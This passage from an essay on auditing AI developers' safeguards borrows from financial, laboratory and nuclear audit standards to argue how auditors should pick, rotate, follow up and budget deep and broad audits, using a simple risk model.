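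If auditors choose safeguards by risk, a company can predict the choice, and the risk analysis may be wrong about where the danger lies, as it effectively was at Davis-Besse. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13* therefore suggests testing some items that auditors would normally leave out and doing some work unannounced. A developer might expect an audit of its biological filter every year, but not of its procedure for closing a former contractor's account.

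The second drawback of choosing a safeguard by judgement is that the result supports weaker conclusions about the others. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), a draft of the main international guidance on such audits, warns that a sample picked by judgement allows no statistical estimate of the uncertainty in the findings. The model's figures for unaudited safeguards assume a random pick. Even a sound developer with ten safeguards, each with a 5 per cent chance of a defect, has a 40 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so an auditor who is good at spotting the weakest safeguard will often find a defect there. That defect is worth finding, but it is weaker evidence against the other nine than a defect in a safeguard picked at random. The audit report should therefore state how the auditor chose the safeguard.

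It should also state whether the developer excluded anything from the audit. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors whose scope is restricted must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. An AI developer may have good reasons to control how an auditor examines a safeguard, for example by requiring the work to be done on its premises. But if the developer controls which safeguard the auditor examines, a clean result is of little use to outsiders.

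### Returning, and combining the two kinds of audit

Deep audits of several safeguards generalise much better than an audit of one. In the model, the risk for an unaudited safeguard is 12 per cent after three clean audits of safeguards picked at random, and just under 8 per cent after five. This holds only if the earlier results are still true when the last result comes in.

The FRC's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised June 2016)* (2016), the British standard on testing financial controls, requires an auditor who relies on an unchanged control to test it again at least once in every three audits. The auditor must also test some controls in each audit instead of leaving them all for one year. A control must be tested in the current audit if it has changed in a way that makes the old evidence less relevant, or if it covers one of the most significant risks.

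If these rules applied to an AI developer, every audit would cover the biological filter, because it protects against one of the worst risks and the company changes it often. Auditors could rotate through safeguards that change more slowly, such as customer vetting or the locks on a server room. The FRC also doesn't let auditors treat a lack of errors in the accounts as evidence that the controls work. By the same reasoning, a year without a known biological attack would not justify leaving the filter out of an audit.

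Laboratories routinely combine deep and broad audits. The *ORA Lab Manual Vol. II* (2022), written for the laboratories of the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends both horizontal audits and vertical ones, which follow one sample through every stage of its handling. It suggests two vertical checks of each analyst's work a year, and the auditor must not have taken part in the analysis.

According to the *Technical Assessor Information and Guidance Document* (2026) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body, assessors concentrate on the management system and cover some technical work halfway through the accreditation period, then do the reverse at the end. NATA says a vertical audit follows the natural flow of the work and covers many of the criteria. But it warns assessors not to judge a process that several activities share, such as document control, without considering how it applies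 to all of them.

An AI developer's process for approving changes is a good example. Tracing the filter would show whether staff approved changes to it properly. A broad reviewer would then sample changes to other safeguards to see whether the same process had worked there. In the model, a clean policy review and a clean deep audit together bring the figure for the unaudited safeguards down to 16 per cent, assuming that the two checks make their mistakes independently. That assumption would fail if both relied on the same interviews with the same manager.

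### After a finding

When an assessor finds a fault, NATA wants to know whether it is isolated or systemic, and whether the laboratory's own checks had already caught it. The NRC has turned these questions into a procedure, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), which applies after certain findings of more than very low significance. Inspectors check whether the plant's owner has established the "extent of condition", which is where else the same fault exists, and the "extent of cause", which is where else the reason behind the fault may have done damage, perhaps in a different form. In the NRC's example, somebody had set up a safety injection system incorrectly. The fire protection staff realised that their own equipment relied on the same method of tagging and aligning valves, so they had their procedure changed and their people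 trained.

For the contractors' traffic at Anthropic, the extent of condition would be every other account with the setting that switched off the filter. The extent of cause is broader, because the underlying problem was that a setting meant for internal work had reached outside accounts. An auditor would look for similar settings on safeguards unrelated to biology, such as the monitoring of AI agents inside the company.

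The NRC also expects the owner to explain why its own tests and reviews missed the fault, and to keep asking why until the remaining causes are beyond its control. This leads the search up the organisation, as it would have at Texas City, from the broken alarm to the maintenance budget. For more serious cases, NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021) has inspectors assess for themselves how far the fault and its causes extend. This is sensible because a company that missed the first fault may miss the next one for the same reason.

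In the model, an auditor's first deep audit has about a 25 per cent chance of finding a defect. If it finds one, the next audit, of a different safeguard, has about a 41 per cent chance. An auditor contracted to examine only one safeguard would have to stop just when further audits had become more worthwhile, so the contract should provide time for them if the first audit finds a defect.

### The objection of cost

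All of this takes a lot of time. NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025) budgets about 420 hours per site for an engineering team inspection of 7 to 12 items. That is roughly four times the 105 to 121 hours the NRC budgets for a team that reviews a broader subject, how a site identifies and resolves its problems. A first audit of an AI safeguard would probably take more work than one of the NRC's items, because the auditor would not have decades of procedures to draw on and would need experts to write and grade new tests.

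The model partly supports the objection. Someone who wants only a general impression of a developer learns about as much from the policy review as from one clean deep audit, and should choose whichever is cheaper. But broad reviews are not always cheap. Wilson and colleagues estimated that accreditation had raised their laboratory's costs by about a third, though they could not properly separate the expense in its accounts.

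A buyer also can't make up the difference by ordering four policy reviews for the price of one deep audit, because the second reviewer would read much the same documents as the first and tend to be wrong about the same companies. The extra hours would be better used on a safeguard with little backup, where a clean result in the model cuts the chance of a double defect from 12.6 to 1.7 per cent.
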